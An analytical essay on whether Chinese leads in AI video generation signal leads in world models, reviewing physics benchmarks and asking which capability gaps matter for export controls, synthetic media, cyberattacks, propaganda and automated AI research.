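The Next Web's *China quietly won AI video* summarises Catherine Thorbecke's argument in Bloomberg Opinion that a model has to learn something about motion, causes and how objects behave to produce a convincing clip. Runway, an American video company, already sells a simulator to robotics and self-driving firms, and its chief executive, Cris Valenzuela, calls the move from video a natural progression. Black Forest Labs is also pursuing world models. On the Artificial Analysis ranking that the article uses, Google was first and the next nine models were Chinese. China also builds most of the world's humanoid robots, which better world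 models could control. Asia Society had already described Seedance 2.0 and Kling 3.0 as early world-model engines in February 2026.

An ordinary video generator has an easier task than a world model because any plausible clip that fits the prompt will do. If the prompt is "a glass falls off a table", the glass can break in many acceptable ways. A world model for a robot has to predict what the robot's own action would cause, and it has to be right many times in a row. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets 100 steps right only 37% of the time.

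Physics-IQ, a benchmark published in January 2025 by a group from Google DeepMind and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests how much video generators learn about physics. The group filmed 66 scenes involving things like falling objects, liquids and magnets, each from three angles and in two takes, for a total of 396 clips. A model receives the beginning of a clip and generates the next five seconds. The scoring compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real clips, and 100% means that the two match as closely as two real takes of the same scene.

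In a test of accuracy in physics, Google's VideoPoet did best, with about 30%. OpenAI's Sora scored 10%, although its clips were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real footage. Across the models, realism was unrelated to this accuracy. This is a serious problem for the inference from video leads, because people voting blind favor clips that look right and never see what would really have happened.

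Scores rose quickly after that. In April 2025 Sand.ai reported 56% for MAGI-1, an ancestor of the model that later topped one of the video leaderboards. MAGI-1 got that score when it was given the first seconds of a scene. It scored about 30% when it was given only a single image, partly because a still doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

A team from ByteDance and several universities used a more controlled design in work presented in 2025. They trained diffusion models on up to three million simulated clips of moving and colliding balls, whose correct paths they could calculate exactly. The models were accurate for speeds and sizes within the range of the training clips. Outside that range, their errors were about ten times as large, and neither bigger models nor more clips solved the problem. In one experiment, every ball in the training clips was one colour and every square another.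 When the model continued a clip of a square in the balls' colour, it turned the square into a ball, because it had matched the clip to the nearest training example instead of learning that objects keep their shape.

The same team got better results when it increased the variety of object combinations in training from six types of scene to 60. The share of physically abnormal clips for new combinations fell from 67% to 10%. A company with very varied footage could therefore train a model to generate plausible video of many everyday scenes without the model learning a general law, since most such scenes combine familiar things.

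Newer video generators can also solve some visual puzzles. In September 2025, Google DeepMind researchers asked Veo 3 to solve small mazes by animating a path through them. It solved 78% within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

Seedance 2.0 and Gemini Omni Flash are far better than the models used in all of these tests, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what video generators can do. Newer trials are still consistent with the finding that a video can look good but get the physics wrong. In DoNews's trial in autumn 2026, Seedance 2.5 won most of the scenes but not the one that tested collisions, and in 虎嗅's trial neither Seedance 2.5 nor MiniMax H3 could make the robot-training video. Each of these results comes from a single prompt, but the robot-training prompt is close to what a robotics firm would need.

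Language models can also build world models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and used it to plan. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. Astra learned to predict these games even though OpenAI had closed its video product months before. Symbolic rules may be less useful for a robot folding laundry, where small differences in force and friction matter, so video could still be the better preparation for robotics.

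A Chinese lead in video is evidence, at most, that Chinese companies have the staff and methods to build good simulators. Determining whether they lead in world models requires a separate test, in which testers give a system an action and compare its prediction with the real outcome.

### Matching the estimate to the question

For export controls, the relevant figure is the gap between Chinese and American models in the skills the controls are meant to slow down. Video is a poor substitute because a leading video model needs far less training compute than a leading language model, so ByteDance's lead in video in spring 2026 is weak evidence that the controls failed. Time unmatched suits this question better than backward lag because it shows how long an American advantage lasts. Neither measure shows how far behind China would be without the controls, which a government wants to know when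 deciding whether to keep them.

The spread of synthetic media depends more on open-weight models than on Chinese ones. AISI points out in its work on cybersecurity that once a model's weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI treats the open-weight lag as preparation time for defenders. By the same reasoning, the release lags in the table suggest that a bank has about five months to prepare between the release of the best closed voice model and an open-weight equal, and a newspaper has about a year for images.

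Those figures apply only to fakes that need the quality of the newest models. A scam call may need only 2025-quality voice generation, which anyone can already download. Hacking is similar. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then months behind the leading models, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. For harms like these, when a downloadable model becomes good enough matters more than how far it trails the best model.

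For propaganda, access to a generator may matter more than its quality. Asia Society argues that video persuades within seconds and reaches people who can't read, so influence goes to whoever supplies the tool that is easiest to use. A slightly worse generator that is cheap and available everywhere could then have more effect than the top-ranked one.

In a race to automate AI research, the relevant lead is the gap between companies on coding and research tasks. Owen, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, reports early evidence that AI can't yet automate that research. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's work, including data analysis and research design. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were roughly tied for first, and open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The three-month lag on Raschka's index may be an underestimate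 for this kind of work.

Public release dates are also the wrong starting point for estimating leads here, because a company can use a model for its own research before customers see it, as Anthropic's staff did with an early version of Mythos Preview. A rival with equally capable public models could still be months behind in the models it uses internally.
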